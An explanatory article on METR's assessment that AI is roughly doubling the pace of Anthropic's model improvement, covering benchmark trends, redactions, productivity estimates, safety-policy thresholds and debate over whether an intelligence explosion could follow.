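Between August 12 and October 29, METR's staff put in roughly as much work at Anthropic as two or three full-time employees would have done. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw employee surveys, counts of code written and records of spending on AI agents. They did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so their conclusions depend on Anthropic's records and what its staff told them.

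METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticizing a company's redactions could affect METR's future access.

The redactions are the biggest weakness of the public report. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern. But the public now has METR's verdict and only part of the reasoning, and METR says that people therefore have to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided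 its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

### Test scores that rise faster

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The models included three that Anthropic had not released, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

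Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year. METR gives several figures, and they measure different things:

| Estimate | Speed-up | Range | Meaning of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analyzing the scores | – | 1.1 to 2.9 | Lowest and highest results |
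| Models from all developers | 1.4 | – | – |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not surprise METR |

METR offered the range of 1.3 to 3 as a judgment about all the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, mislabels it a confidence interval. The calculated interval is 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it is narrower than the real uncertainty.

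The wider range, from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, comes from changing assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Suppose a new model passes a group of tests that its predecessor failed. How much the model has improved depends on how much harder those tests are than the old ones. Researchers have to choose how to space the tests on a difficulty scale, and most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well.

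According to Bot Mutiny, the lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make its later improvement look bigger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case even a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration.

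The unreleased models make a lasting speed-up in progress look more likely. A single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the results from the public models alone. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and a single jump explains the full set less easily.

All of this concerns what METR calls well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but says it's unclear how well it applies to more complex work. METR gave some reason for caution in March 2026, when it found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI agents' code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. But METR also says that AECI has at times grown more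 slowly than the real-world effects of Anthropic's models, so the score could instead understate the speed-up.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more of it each year, but it already did so before October 2025. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role at first, but guesses that by October 2026 about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic stopped using AI for research, it would still improve its models about 1.2 times as fast as before the acceleration, because the other 20% of the extra speed would remain.

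The evidence for that figure is mostly redacted, and METR calls the judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR answers that a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but none of them can explain why it has lasted.

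In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program. Now that AI does much of the programming, they try far more ideas. AI is helping human researchers in this case, and METR reports that it can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

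Employees also voted by emoji in informal Slack polls on how much more productive AI made them. The average for the best internal model was about 12 times, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. People can easily overestimate such effects, and a person who does their own tasks faster doesn't necessarily produce more value. In a survey on AI use that METR (2026) published in May, the typical participant reported working three times as fast but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times.

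Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions this means coding agents alone at least doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree, and the argument depends on each line being as good and as concise as before. The estimate also depends on how much coding contributes to research. In a simple model where coding and other work matter equally, eight times the code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. If coding has a quarter of the total weight, the result is 8^0.25, or about 1.7.

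### Why researchers may be ten times faster but progress only twice as fast

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) shows how a twelvefold gain in productivity and a doubled rate of progress could both be roughly right, though they seem hard to reconcile. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Her argument starts from the fact that AI improves through both better software and more training compute. If each used to provide half of the progress and training compute grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast to double total progress, because its contribution has to rise from one half of the old total to three halves. If software used to provide two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast.

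Improving software takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of research labor, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, and gets a range of four to nine times as much labor. She then raises her estimate to about ten times because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas faster.

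Her result is close to the figure of 12 times from the Slack polls, which she finds surprising. The match is only weak confirmation because both numbers are very uncertain. Nobody has been able to establish the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally, either. If computing power for experiments were a much tighter bottleneck, even unlimited labor might not triple progress in software.

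If METR is right that the rate has doubled and that AI is the main reason, extra research labor must already have achieved a lot without an equal increase in experiments. This is some evidence against the most severe versions of the computing bottleneck. The evidence would be stronger if the public report gave figures for Anthropic's experiments, because the company may also have had more computing power for them than before.

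### The line Anthropic drew for itself

Anthropic had already set a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments. In Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models are improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the reason, rather than more computing power or other resources. By that point, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

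In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version it gave METR was less definite. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote there that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. From the numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Not yet" 2 is an accurate description of 1.97, but "about 2" would have been much more informative.

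METR assessed that report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

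METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. The survey Anthropic relied on was too small, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. That objection looks stronger now, since METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI that assists people.

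In early November, Anthropic said in a document for investors before its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it has already done so. She may be right, but METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compares the current rate with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's models improved unusually fast during part of that earlier period, a rate twice METR's baseline could still fall short of the threshold.

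Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because a full account could show other companies how to go faster. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how its position compared with its policy.

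### A doubled rate and a rising rate

An intelligence explosion needs a rate of progress that keeps rising. METR found a rate about twice as high as the old one, and a year of higher scores is compatible with very different futures. Suppose the rate doubles at the start of the first year. It could then stay there, double again every year, or lose half of the remaining gain every year. In years' worth of progress at the old rate, the totals are:

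| Years since the change | Rate stays doubled | Rate doubles every year | Gain halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 62 | 6.9 |

METR's data cover about one year since the change, which corresponds to the top row, where all three futures look the same. (A real change would be more gradual, and the scores within that year contain some information about its shape, but only a few models have come out in that time.)

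Even so, keeping progress at twice its old rate would require AI to contribute more each year, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose the efficiency of AI software used to double every year, and the returns ratio is 1, so research effort also had to double every year. At twice the old rate, efficiency quadruples every year, and research effort must quadruple too. If hiring and new computers still only double research effort each year, AI's contribution must also double each year to make up the difference.

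If AI's contribution instead jumped once and then stayed the same, progress would speed up for a while and gradually return to its old rate. So if AI is the main reason the rate doubled, its contribution must keep growing for the rate to stay doubled, and must grow even faster for the rate to rise further. The poll results are consistent with a growing contribution, since the reported gains roughly doubled within a few months.

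METR says that some measures of growth have recently risen further, and that it may be underestimating the acceleration if it gives these measures too little weight. It saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments that would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. The details are redacted. METR concludes there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

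Cotra expects AI to speed up researchers more and more as it improves. She says that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's measurements can't yet show whether the acceleration will compound.

### How much of the research AI does by itself

Whether the rate keeps rising depends partly on how quickly AI takes over the work that people still do. Anthropic publishes a measure of this, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the measure depends on how well Claude judges who led a project.

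Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may almost fully automate it by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line from 1% of the work in February 2026 to 26% in August reaches half in February 2027 and all of it a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches half by October 2026. The remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate, in which case both curves give dates that are too early.

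The share of work that AI does also doesn't measure how much it contributes to progress. Claude could lead a quarter of all projects without leading any of the ones that matter most, which would fit METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

On November 17, OpenAI found that its model GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold describes how useful a model is, not how fast OpenAI's models are improving. The next level, Critical, includes a rate of improvement. A model reaches it by fully automating AI research, which could show up as a whole generation of improvement in a fifth of the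 time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That would be a much bigger speed-up than the one METR found at Anthropic.

In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a joint paper on where this might lead. They included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. This claim is about the length of projects AI could handle and isn't a prediction of an intelligence explosion by that date.

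### Doubts that came before METR's report

The best-known recent case against a strong feedback loop is Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published on September 27, less than six weeks before METR's assessment. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that the feedback loop is only a tenth to a fifth as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

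A simple example shows how much that would matter. Suppose a loop has a fifth of the strength it needs, so that every improvement in AI leads to another a fifth as large. One unit of progress from outside the loop then produces

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25

units in total. At a tenth of the strength, the total is about 1.11. AI would add something to human progress, but the additions would quickly fade, however many rounds followed.

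Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment contradicts this for one company, Anthropic, whose internal scores show acceleration. The evidence is clearest in models that outsiders couldn't see in September. Naam had said that better data were needed and that he might be another forecaster who underestimated AI.

His calculation about the strength of the loop is harder to test against METR's findings. METR estimated how much today's AI speeds up research, but the strength of the loop depends on how much more speed the next improvement will bring. If AI doubled the pace of research and then brought no further gains, METR could still get the same result for a while, even though the loop would fade.

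Naam and Cotra agree that progress gets harder. Naam argues that better AI may therefore be needed just to maintain the pace, while Cotra uses the same point to show how much AI must already be contributing. They disagree about whether AI's contribution will grow faster than the difficulty. METR's work makes Cotra's side more plausible than it was in September, but it doesn't settle the question.

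*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham summarized for METR in July, models whether the feedback could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. According to Bot Mutiny, the material redacted from METR's later assessment includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. These are among the information that people outside Anthropic would most need to test such a model.

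Also in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do research by themselves. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Kirgis's team repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

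This test covered only two cases, and the internal models METR studied in October are newer and more capable than the ones tested. But METR's findings don't contradict the test's results. An agent that can program any experiment but can't tell which results are worth publishing would be extremely useful to a researcher who can tell, and most of the speed-up METR describes seems to come from that kind of partnership.
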